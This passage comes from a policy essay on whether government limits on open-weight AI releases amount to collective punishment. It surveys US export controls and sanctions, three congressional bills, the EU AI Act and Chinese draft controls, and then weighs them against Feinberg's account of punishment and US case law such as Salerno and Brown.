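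Customers lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without any finding that they had done something wrong, including American customers, whom the order did not cover. A critic could make the same complaint about an open-weight ban, so the complaint is about how broadly a government acts rather than about publishing weights. However, the order was easier to undo than a release of weights would have been, because Anthropic could turn the models back on when the department reversed its decision.

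Companies have limited means of challenging the US Commerce Department's refusal of an export licence. A company can appeal to a senior official in the same department, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the court review that ordinarily applies to government agencies, leaving mainly constitutional claims. Users do not apply for the licence, so they cannot appeal a refusal.

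### Bans on hosting and business use

A hosting ban would forbid companies to run a model on servers for themselves or their customers.

A 2019 executive order already gives the Commerce Department a legal basis for bans like this. It lets the department prohibit transactions in information technology that comes from a "foreign adversary" and poses an undue risk. In June 2024 the department used this power to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling software to Americans, after investigating the company and considering its written response. But in January 2025 it used the same power to issue a rule against connected cars with certain Chinese or Russian software or hardware, without investigating each manufacturer.

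A ban on Chinese models could follow either example. If the department followed the Kaspersky case, it would have to make findings about a particular company, such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, and that company could respond. If it followed the car rule, it would have to justify its concern about Chinese models in general, and companies could comment on the draft but would not get individual hearings. The hosting order that the White House considered in 2025 was closer to the car rule. It was not a complete ban, because a careful company could have met its security and liability conditions, but those conditions applied only to Chinese models.

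Governments have gone further in restricting their own use. Australia, Taiwan and several American states, including Texas, barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025. These blanket bans rest on general concerns about data and security rather than on the conduct of particular officials. But the governments are acting as employers deciding which software their staff may use at work, and everyone else can still download the model.

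### Sanctions on named developers

An interagency committee can put a company on the Entity List only if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is acting or may act against American security or foreign policy. The government does not have to prove this in court first. A majority of the committee can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A listed company can ask the committee to reconsider, but the Export Control Reform Act lets courts review little of the committee's decision.

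The export blacklist additions of November 24, 2026 are an example of a case against named companies. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), the Commerce Department listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies affiliated with Megaspeed, a firm it suspected of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. After opening the case in 2024, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, inspected the site with Singaporean officials and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. Alibaba publishes Qwen, but the listing was about chips and does not restrict anyone's use of the model. According to Frontado's *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (2026), the government also added Alibaba in June 2026 to its list of Chinese military companies, which mainly limits business with the Pentagon.

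DeepSeek has come closer to a listing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the blacklist, but the administration held off. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report that dates the approval to 2025 and attributes the delay to a wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. If the administration lists DeepSeek during a later trade dispute, the company will have reason to suspect that its own conduct was not the deciding factor.

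Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but the threat had led to no reported action against Moonshot by early December. The November additions included neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek.

Adding a laboratory to the Entity List might also do less to keep Americans from using its models than supporters expect. The list formally restricts what people send *to* a listed company, and someone who downloads published weights from a third party's website sends the developer nothing. Companies might still avoid the models for fear of breaking the rules, particularly if they want technical support from the developer.

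Treasury sanctions are broader because they can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. But the main sanctions law exempts "information or informational materials", and American courts relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A ban on downloading weights would probably lead to a similar dispute. A sanctioned company can petition the Treasury and then sue, but the law lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone. Detainees in Israeli courts face the same problem, though with their liberty at stake.

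### The White House review

Days before June 4, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most advanced of their time), as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The White House finished the details in August but did not publish them.

Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* uses leaked details to describe a framework under which government reviewers examine a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before the developer releases it. The framework covers only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. Tech Brew suggests two reasons for leaving out open weights: downloaders can remove a model's safeguards, so reviewing them would mean little, and the administration wants American companies to publish more open models and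 compete with the Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source".

The explanation about safeguards is weak. If downloaders can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, reviewers have reason to review it more carefully and should test what it can do without them. In a related criticism, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

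The White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They also describe approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. The word "voluntary" may therefore understate the pressure on closed-model developers.

### The three bills in Congress

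Three proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues, who compared the proposals, describe no distinction between open and closed models in any of them. None has become law, and Congress has been slow with AI bills generally. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September.

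Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the original version of the FRONTIER bill, which Trahan has since revised. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. It treats releasing open weights as a normal way to deploy a model, because its definition of "deploy" includes making the model available for others to modify or copy.

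A company that has been selling access to such a model may want to publish the weights. The July text gives releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new risk assessment. The company would then have to publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the time it releases the weights. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. One with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety measures continuously.

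None of these duties requires permission to publish. The government can stop a release only with an emergency order, and the Secretary of Commerce must first find in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. If time is short, the Secretary can issue a provisional 45-day order based on a preliminary determination. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

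This procedure is more demanding than the one for West Bank detention orders, which a commander can renew indefinitely on the same grounds. But only the developer can request the hearing, and users have no say in it even though they would also lose the model. The order also covers only the developer's own activities, so it would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. To prevent misuse of such a model, the Secretary would have to act before publication, based on a prediction that it would be misused.

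The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer could invoke this exception by showing that a textbook already contains the information its model provides, but not by showing that another open-weight model provides it. The government could therefore restrict a new release even if it makes little difference to what an attacker can already do.

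Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have overridden some of them. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR bill on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, rather than the government, would verify the models. FRONTIER lets a developer publish unless the government finds a serious danger, whereas MONITOR would keep safe and dangerous models alike unpublished during the review. Less advanced models would need no licence, so the limit still depends on a model's abilities.

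Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the **SAFE AI** proposal on November 19 and a discussion draft in early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process" and describes the emergency power as one for a "serious and immediate danger". That power would apply almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

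The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could burden open-weight developers more, because they can't correct or switch off copies that other people hold. The scope of the liability depends largely on whose intent the word "unintended" refers to. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the user intended the attack but the developer didn't. Holding the developer liable in that case would come close to making developers answer for their users' crimes, whereas liability limited to models that act without anyone directing them would make developers answer for their own products.

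### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, neither bans open weights nor requires a licence to publish them. Developers of general-purpose models have to document how the model works, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free licence. A licence that restricts commercial use doesn't qualify.

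The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission and can present evidence that its model does not pose such a risk. If the Commission disagrees, the developer has to test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. According to a recital in the Act, early notice is especially important for models that a developer plans to open-source, because compliance may be harder after release.

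Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine one that refuses. The developer can challenge its decisions in the EU courts. A recall makes sense for a faulty car or a closed model, but it would achieve little once people have copied a model's weights. This is one reason *Beyond the Binary* describes current frameworks as poorly equipped for advanced open-weight models.

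The European rule presumes that a model above a threshold of computing power is dangerous, but the developer can rebut that presumption, so the rule is less crude than a bare limit on computing power. It treats smaller open-weight developers more lightly than their closed competitors, but treats the largest open-weight and closed developers the same.

### China's draft controls

China has not barred open releases either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese officials could certainly stop them, "whether through legal or other means", and infers that they did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese systems or a demonstration that a model can help create a new pathogen might change their minds, though they could respond with other safeguards instead of stopping publication.

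In China, the legal scholar Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a plan to sort open models into tiers at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers would file paperwork with the regulator for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls, and core national security technology would in principle stay unpublished. Another legal scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to forbid publishing weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Both proposals base their limits on what a model can do, and neither had become law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August. By then, the Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

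On October 16, China's government published draft export controls. They would add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of restricted and prohibited exports, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The draft would prohibit exporting the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation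 models, advanced agents* (2026) interprets the controls as aimed at the strongest models.

The draft covers running a restricted model abroad but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American order against Anthropic, by contrast, treated foreigners' access to a hosted model as an export. Under the draft, a Chinese company could keep selling foreigners online access to a closed model but need a licence to give them the model itself.

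The proposed controls exclude technology that is already public through open-source releases, so weights now in circulation would stay lawful. New weights are a harder case because they are not public until the developer publishes them. The draft also provides simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some releases would need permission first. The commerce ministry said most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. Public consultation closed on November 15, and in the meantime exporters have to register certain transfers. None of the press accounts describes a way for developers to appeal, and a developer who received only a private warning from an official would have even less to appeal against.

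### Which of these limits are blanket

For the collective-punishment objection, a limit is blanket if it restricts an open-weight model without any finding about what the model can do or what its developer has done. The table applies this test.

| Measure | Kind | What the government must show | Blanket limit on open weights? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley bill (2025) | Category ban | The technology is Chinese | Yes | Not law |
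| Ban by country of origin | Category ban | The model is Chinese | Yes | Discussed in July 2026 |
| ENFORCE Act (2024) | Export control | The AI system threatens security | Not by itself; Commerce would have set the scope | Never became law |
| Category 4E091 (2025) | Export control with a capability threshold | Training took over 10²⁶ operations | No; it exempted published weights | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
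| Order on two Anthropic models (2026) | Export control | Nothing about individual users | No; both models were closed | Lifted |
| White House order on hosting (2025) | Hosting ban with conditions | The model is Chinese | Yes, unless the host met the conditions | Not adopted |
| Entity List designation of DeepSeek | Sanction | Specific facts about the company | No | Approved by a panel, then held back |
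| White House review | Capability rule | The model is closed, state-of-the-art and a security risk | No; it leaves out open weights | Final but unpublished |
| FRONTIER | Capability rule | Over 10²⁶ operations for the duties; imminent catastrophic risk for an order | No | Revised bill |
| MONITOR | Capability rule | The model is advanced enough to need approval | No | Announced December 3 |
| SAFE AI | Capability rule | The model fails safety standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | No | Discussion draft |
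| EU AI Act | Capability rule | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No | In force |
| China's draft catalogue | Export control based on capability and use | The technology is on the list | No | Consultation closed November 15 |

The blanket limits in the table all concern Chinese models, and none is in force. The collective-punishment objection is therefore strongest against measures that American politicians have discussed or proposed but not adopted. The measures most likely to affect American open-weight developers are capability rules, which require the government to establish something about the model first, even if only how much computation its training took.

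A computing threshold is a rough test because a model's size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. MONITOR also makes every advanced model wait for approval, including those that turn out to be safe. Still, a developer can plan around a threshold or ask for a review, but Moonshot can't avoid a restriction that applies to it because it is Chinese.

The distinction matters less for users. A capability rule that blocks a dangerous model keeps it from hospitals as well as hackers, and none of the American bills or the European and Chinese rules lets a hospital show that it would use the weights responsibly.

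## Whether a release limit is a punishment

Since 2006, Americans who buy cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine have had to show identification and sign a log, because a small number of buyers were turning the drug into methamphetamine. The law inconveniences every buyer, but hardly anyone takes it as an accusation. A critic who calls a release limit collective punishment has to show that the limit, unlike the cold-medicine law, holds people responsible for what others did and punishes them for it.

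### Feinberg on punishment and group liability

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965) that punishment combines hard treatment, such as prison or a fine, with the community's condemnation of what the offender did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*, Feinberg used condemnation to separate punishment from "nonpunitive penalties" such as parking tickets and demotions. Severity alone doesn't determine whether a measure is a punishment. A shoplifter's weekend in jail is a punishment, but a healthy traveller's quarantine is not, even if it lasts for weeks.

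Condemnation is also directed at someone. A prisoner's children may suffer more than he does, but *The Expressive Theory*, Pomona College lecture notes on Feinberg, explains that the state harms the children without punishing them, because it expresses no hostility towards them.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can punish an innocent person. Susan Dimock holds that a penal system can only victimize the innocent, not punish them. H. L. A. Hart allowed for "sub-standard" cases, in which the authorities punish people they don't believe to be offenders. Both the collective-punishment objection and the Geneva Conventions' ban on collective penalties depend on Hart's wider usage. Dimock's definition would dismiss the charge too quickly, because it implies that an army that burns down a village in revenge for an ambush hasn't punished the innocent villagers.

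Officials can also condemn people without saying so. Feinberg discussed *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), in which the United States had deported a man for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s and then stopped his old-age pension. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that stopping the pension was not punishment. The statute contained no words of blame, but it took pensions from people deported on grounds like his, and that loss seems to have expressed condemnation.

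Feinberg's later essay "Collective Responsibility" (1968) asks when a group can answer for harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out his four arrangements:

- The whole group is liable for what one or a few members did, although the others are not at fault.
- Every member shares a fault, but only some of them cause harm. Feinberg's example is people who drive home drunk, one of whom hits somebody.
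- Every member contributes to the harm, as in a mob.
- The group itself is at fault in a way that does not divide among its members, as a large company might be.

The complaint on behalf of legitimate users is about liability without fault. Feinberg thought such liability typically belongs to groups with strong solidarity, whose members share a "large community of interest" and see the well-being of each as depending on the well-being of all. The encyclopedia's example is clans in harsh parts of central Asia, where a family may accept punishment for one member's wrong. The people who download Kimi K3 might include a hospital, a student and a ransomware gang, with only the file in common. In *Collective Responsibility*, Lewis (1948) went further and denied that anyone can be ethically responsible for another person's conduct. On either view, a release limit that made downloaders answerable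 for each other's crimes would be indefensible.

### The tests in American law

American courts face a similar question when a law takes something from people without a trial. They usually apply a list of seven questions from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963). Francisco Mendoza-Martinez, an American by birth, went to Mexico in 1942 to avoid the draft and automatically lost his citizenship under a federal law. The court listed the seven questions for deciding whether a law is penal and warned that the answers "may often point in differing directions", but it decided the case mainly on history. When Congress debated an earlier version of the law in 1865, both supporters and opponents had called the loss of citizenship a penalty. The court therefore treated it as a punishment that the government could not impose without a criminal trial.

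Courts usually accept a legislature's claim that it is regulating rather than punishing, unless the evidence to the contrary is very strong. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court let Kansas confine a sex offender indefinitely after his prison term. It reasoned that the state used his past crimes only as evidence of danger, and that the threat of confinement was unlikely to deter people with his kind of disorder.

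*United States v. Salerno* (1987) is closer to the detention cases. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 let judges jail dangerous defendants before trial, and prosecutors used it against Anthony Salerno, whom they described as the boss of the Genovese crime family. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law six to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist first asked whether Congress had meant to punish, and concluded that it had not. He then asked whether the detention served some other purpose and whether it was excessive for that purpose. He found that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose and that the detention was not excessive, because the law covered only serious crimes, limited how long detention could last and gave each defendant a prompt hearing. At the hearing, the defendant could cross-examine witnesses, and the government had to prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence.

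In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law can be a punishment even if its purpose is to prevent harm. Archie Brown, a San Francisco longshoreman and an open Communist, sat on the executive board of his union local. A 1959 law made this a crime for any member of the Communist Party, because Congress feared that Communists would call strikes for political ends. Brown received a six-month sentence, although nobody had accused him of proposing such a strike. The Court struck the law down as a bill of attainder, an act by which a legislature punishes named people or an identifiable group without a trial. The government argued that Congress had only wanted to prevent strikes. Chief Justice Earl Warren answered that imprisonment is still a punishment even though society uses it partly to prevent future harm.

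In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Brown*, Warren accepted rules that keep people out of certain jobs. He thought Congress could have described the conduct or characteristics that make someone likely to call political strikes, and left courts and juries to decide who fitted the description. Instead, Congress had decided that Communists did. Warren wrote that even if some Communists would misuse union office, it did not follow that all members shared their purposes. The four dissenters wanted to treat the naming of a group as only one of several circumstances to weigh.

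Congress had judged Communists as a group, whereas a judge had to find that Salerno himself was dangerous. That difference helps reconcile the two rulings, which seem to conflict over whether prevention counts as punishment.

### Three release limits under the tests

No court appears to have applied these tests to a limit on open weights, so the answers in the table are assessments. They cover a rule based on a model's capabilities, a ban on models from one country, and sanctions on a laboratory accused of copying a rival's model.

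| *Mendoza-Martinez* question | Capability rule | Ban by country of origin | Sanctions for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it impose a restraint? | Yes, on publishing | Yes, on importing, hosting or use | Yes, on doing business |
| Has history treated it as punishment? | No; licensing of dangerous products is common | Mostly no; embargoes usually count as trade or security policy | Sometimes; courts have treated exclusion from a profession as punishment |
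| Does it depend on knowing wrongdoing? | No | No | In practice yes, since the accusation is covert copying |
| Does it serve retribution or deterrence? | Only by deterring breaches of the rule | It may, if lawmakers adopt it in response to copying | Yes, both |
| Is the behaviour already a crime? | No | No | Disputed |
| Does it have another purpose? | Preventing catastrophic misuse | Preventing foreign influence or sabotage | Preventing more copying |
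| Is it excessive for that purpose? | Depends on the threshold and the marginal risk | Probably, for models that are harmless | Depends on how far it affects users |

#### A capability rule

The capability rule looks like regulation by nearly every test. The same is true under *Salerno*'s questions, unless the threshold is far too low. The rule is also general under *Brown*, because the legislature describes a kind of model and a regulator determines which models fit. For comparison, Warren cited an 1889 case in which West Virginia required physicians to qualify for a licence. The Supreme Court saw no attainder because the requirements applied to anyone who wanted to practise.

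*Brown* also explains why a general rule about a dangerous object accuses nobody. The government had defended the ban on Communist union officers by pointing to a banking law that kept securities underwriters from serving as bank directors. Warren rejected the comparison because Congress had barred the underwriters on the grounds that holding both positions would tempt anyone, so if the law condemned at all, it "condemns all men". A legislature that restricts a model capable of designing a pathogen similarly assumes that somebody among thousands or millions of downloaders will probably misuse it. The legislature doesn't need to suspect any particular person.

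Such a rule can also take effect before anyone has misused a model, when there is no crime to blame on innocent people. The rule does treat each user as someone who might do harm, which a user may find insulting, but airport security treats every passenger the same way.

Thresholds based on computing power are a harder case. Warren allowed a legislature to use shorthand, so if a disease causes seizures, a law about dangerous machinery can name the disease instead of the symptom. A limit of 10²⁶ operations is inexact shorthand for dangerous capability. That is a reason to redraw the rule, but it is still a rule about objects and involves no judgment about anyone's character or past conduct.

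#### A ban by country of origin

A model is not dangerous just because it is Chinese. Kimi K3 and versions of Qwen small enough to run on a phone are both Chinese, so a government that bans both needs a reason that applies to both.

One possible reason is that Beijing could order any company under its control to insert hidden flaws or censor a model's answers. Like the reasoning behind the banking law, this is based on the pressure that any company in that position would face, whatever its record. It may be a poor argument for banning weights that an American hospital has tested and runs offline, but it does not assume that the hospital or the developer has done anything wrong.

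If Washington instead adopted the same ban in response to copying, Alibaba, Z.ai and a Chinese university laboratory that had never used an American model would all lose American users because of what Moonshot allegedly did. That is attribution in the strict sense, and if officials presented the ban as a response to theft, it would also carry the condemnation needed to satisfy Feinberg's definition. Of the three limits, a category ban adopted for this reason best fits the charge of collective punishment, and the uninvolved Chinese developers would be the people punished.

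American courts would probably not call a release limit punishment, even where the moral case for calling it that is fairly strong. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using products of Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, and named the company in the law. Kaspersky argued that this was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or group without trial, which the Constitution forbids. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim in 2018, accepting that Congress was protecting government computers from a risk of Russian interference. The same court rejected a similar claim by TikTok in December 2024. An order from the Commerce Department would be even harder to challenge on this ground, because the ban applies to legislatures and courts have mostly declined to extend it to executive agencies.

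#### Sanctions on a laboratory accused of copying

A sanction for distillation is the most punitive of the three, but it is not a collective punishment for the laboratory, because it responds to a specific alleged wrong by a named company. If Moonshot did what the White House accuses it of, which Moonshot denies, it would bear the consequences of its own conduct. Its natural complaint would be about proof and procedure.

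Anthropic has made copying technically harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a feature that prevents users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning. As these defences improve, a government has less need for sanctions to prevent copying, and a sanction looks more like retaliation for copying that has already happened.

### When users pay for a reprisal

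A reprisal is a harm that one party inflicts in response to another's wrong, and the harm often falls on people who had no part in the dispute. US restrictions on chips and computing show how this happens, although they are not release limits. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Its users in every country would then wait longer for new models.

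On Feinberg's account, these users are like the prisoner's children. The government harms them without punishing them, because nobody condemns them. But a prison sentence would work equally well if the father had no children, while a sanction that forbids Americans to use Moonshot's models works through the users' loss. It hurts the company only because Americans stop using the models. Aharon Barak objected to something similar, at far higher stakes, in *Does v. Ministry of Defense*, when he refused to let Israel detain Lebanese prisoners who posed no danger themselves as leverage.

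Open weights worsen the mismatch between the company a ban is meant to penalize and the people it harms. Moonshot earns revenue from customers who pay for its online service, but usually not from people who download the weights and run them on their own computers. A ban on downloading would therefore harm users a great deal, while Moonshot would lose mainly influence and reputation.

Even so, nobody holds the users responsible for the copying, although they suffer for another party's alleged wrong and their suffering is part of the plan. "Using bystanders as leverage" would therefore describe their grievance more accurately than "collective punishment", and many people would consider it almost as bad.

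### The developer's own act

A legislature can hold a developer that publishes weights answerable for crimes that strangers commit with the model, or it can require the developer to take care before publishing. American gun law mostly does only the second. A 2005 federal statute shields gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their guns, with exceptions for defective products and some breaches of the law. But licensed dealers must generally run background checks on buyers, and gun makers still need a federal licence, which people don't take to mean that the makers are to blame for shootings.

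A developer can be at fault without sharing in a stranger's crime, as Feinberg's example of drunk drivers shows. Everyone who drives home drunk takes the same unjustified risk, but only a driver who hits somebody is guilty of the injury. A company that publishes a very capable model without checking whether it could help someone build a biological weapon also takes an unjustified risk, even if no terrorist ever downloads it. A company that runs careful tests and finds nothing does not share that fault. Unlike a ban on all open-weight models, a testing requirement distinguishes between these two companies.

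Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, proposes dividing responsibility according to control. In his dri.es post, he makes developers responsible for training, testing and release, repositories such as Hugging Face for security checks on the files they host, and whoever builds a product on the model for what data and tools it can reach. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. He compares this to the rules against drunk driving. The state licenses drivers and sets a blood alcohol limit, and in many states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. The bar is responsible for serving the drink because it could have refused. In philosophy, Szigeti's *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control* treats control as a condition of responsibility that plausibly applies to groups as well as individuals.

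If people are responsible only for what they can control, a duty that nobody could fulfil is unfair. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety certifications that the most advanced open-weight models could not satisfy, because a developer can't update other people's copies or enforce safeguards on them. Such a law would in practice end open release of those models without explicitly banning it. If it also fined developers whenever a downloader misused a copy, it would penalize them for choices made entirely by someone else.

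Critics of the control argument reply that the developer gave up control voluntarily. A zookeeper who opens a cage can't excuse himself by saying that he no longer controlled the tiger when it reached the street. The analogy is unfair in one respect, because a criminal, unlike a tiger, chooses what to do and so bears most of the guilt for the crime. But the developer's defence still has a real weakness, because the developer chose to publish the model and could foresee that doing so would mean losing control of it.

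Buytaert concedes that once a developer publishes a model that greatly helps people cause a catastrophe, it may be too late to prevent one. He would let a government block publication only if there were clear evidence that the release would make such harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, though he expected one eventually.

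Responsibility can also be forward-looking, assigned to whoever could prevent the harm, regardless of blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* discusses whether this approach is mainly pragmatic and what place fairness has in it. On pragmatic grounds, responsibility before the release of open weights nearly always falls on the developer. Fairness limits how much a government can demand on that basis. Tests and a delay are burdens of the developer's own project. The complaint about attribution is right about unlimited liability for every crime committed with the model, which would make the developer pay for what strangers do.

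### Could downloaders police one another?

Some defenders of group liability justify it without claiming that the members are to blame. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in "Collective Sanctions" (2003) that sanctioning a group can make sense because its members are well placed to identify and control the wrongdoer. They know things that the police don't, and the threat of a shared penalty gives them a reason to act. Under frankpledge, a system used in medieval England, men belonged to groups of about ten, and if one of them committed a crime, the others had to produce him or pay a fine. Employers are liable for careless employees partly for the same reason, since an employer can train or fire them.

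The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Levinson's idea a "troubling proposal". It says the US Navy's practice of cancelling shore leave for a whole crew because of a few sailors hurts morale and mostly fails. A ship's crew should be close to the ideal case for collective punishment, because the sailors live together and know each other by name.

People who download open weights have no membership list and can't expel anyone. A small business in Ohio can't know that a stranger in another country is using the same model to write malware, and couldn't stop him if it did. Philosophers call such a group an aggregate. Virginia Held has argued that even an unorganized collection of people can be responsible for failing to organize. She imagines three pedestrians who find an injured man trapped in a collapsed building and do nothing. But unlike the downloaders, the pedestrians can see the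 problem and talk to each other.

Release limits also aren't designed to produce this kind of policing. The threat works only if the group can avoid the penalty by behaving well, and no proposal for a category ban promises to lift the ban if users report more criminals. Governments therefore can't defend these limits on Levinson's grounds, and they haven't tried to. They have to justify the limits by what they prevent.

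Levinson's argument fits developers somewhat better. Few companies can train the most advanced models, they watch one another closely, and many publish through Hugging Face. If American companies believed that one reckless release would bring restrictions on all of them, they would have good reason to agree on testing standards and refuse business with anyone who ignored them. But they could do little about Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot, so a threat that depended on those laboratories' behaviour would mostly just worry American firms.

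### Unfair without being a punishment

Even if a release limit is regulation and accuses nobody, the objector can reasonably reply that a government may still impose it unfairly, and that not being accused does little to make up for losing a useful tool.

Justice Thurgood Marshall made this argument in his *Salerno* dissent, complaining that the majority could "merely redefine any measure which is claimed to be punishment as 'regulation'" and so make the constitutional problem disappear. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime, often at night, and letting judges impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on anyone without a job. By the majority's reasoning, the curfew would count as regulation because its aim would be public safety rather than punishment. Marshall thought this absurd, and most people would agree that the curfew wrongs an unemployed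 person who has never hurt anyone.

His curfew example is a weaker objection to a capability rule than to a category ban. The curfew sorts people by a trait statistically linked to crime, whereas a capability rule sorts models by what they can do. A ban by country of origin is closer to the curfew, because it sorts developers by nationality and treats a harmless model as suspect. If most American users can switch to another good model, the ban burdens them much less than a curfew would.

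The *Salerno* majority upheld detention not only because it considered detention "regulation" but also because each defendant had a hearing and the government had to prove that he was dangerous. Users have no comparable hearing under any release limit now in force or before Congress. Losing access to a model is far less serious than losing one's liberty, so users may not be entitled to a hearing. But without one, the fairness of the limit depends almost entirely on the other part of Rehnquist's test, whether the restriction is excessive relative to the danger it is supposed to prevent.

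## Why misuse cannot be judged user by user once weights are public

Judging users individually requires evidence about each one. A company that runs a closed model collects some of this evidence automatically because every request passes through its computers, but nobody collects it about people who run downloaded weights on their own machines. The objection is therefore right that release limits restrict people without individual proof of misuse. How much that matters depends on how good such evidence would be, and on whether a rule about a model needs evidence about people at all.

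### What a closed provider can do about a suspect

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company responds when someone seems to be misusing its Claude models. Detection tools, staff or outside partners flag suspicious activity. Investigators examine what the user was doing and how, and identify who is behind it where the evidence allows. The company then bans the accounts involved and uses what it learned to improve its safeguards. Government agencies can also request a user's records. According to Anthropic, an American agency can ask it to preserve data for 90 days, but that request alone doesn't oblige the company to hand anything over.

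A provider can also refuse a single request, or give a weaker answer, without judging the person who sent it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic had agreed to tell people when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns.

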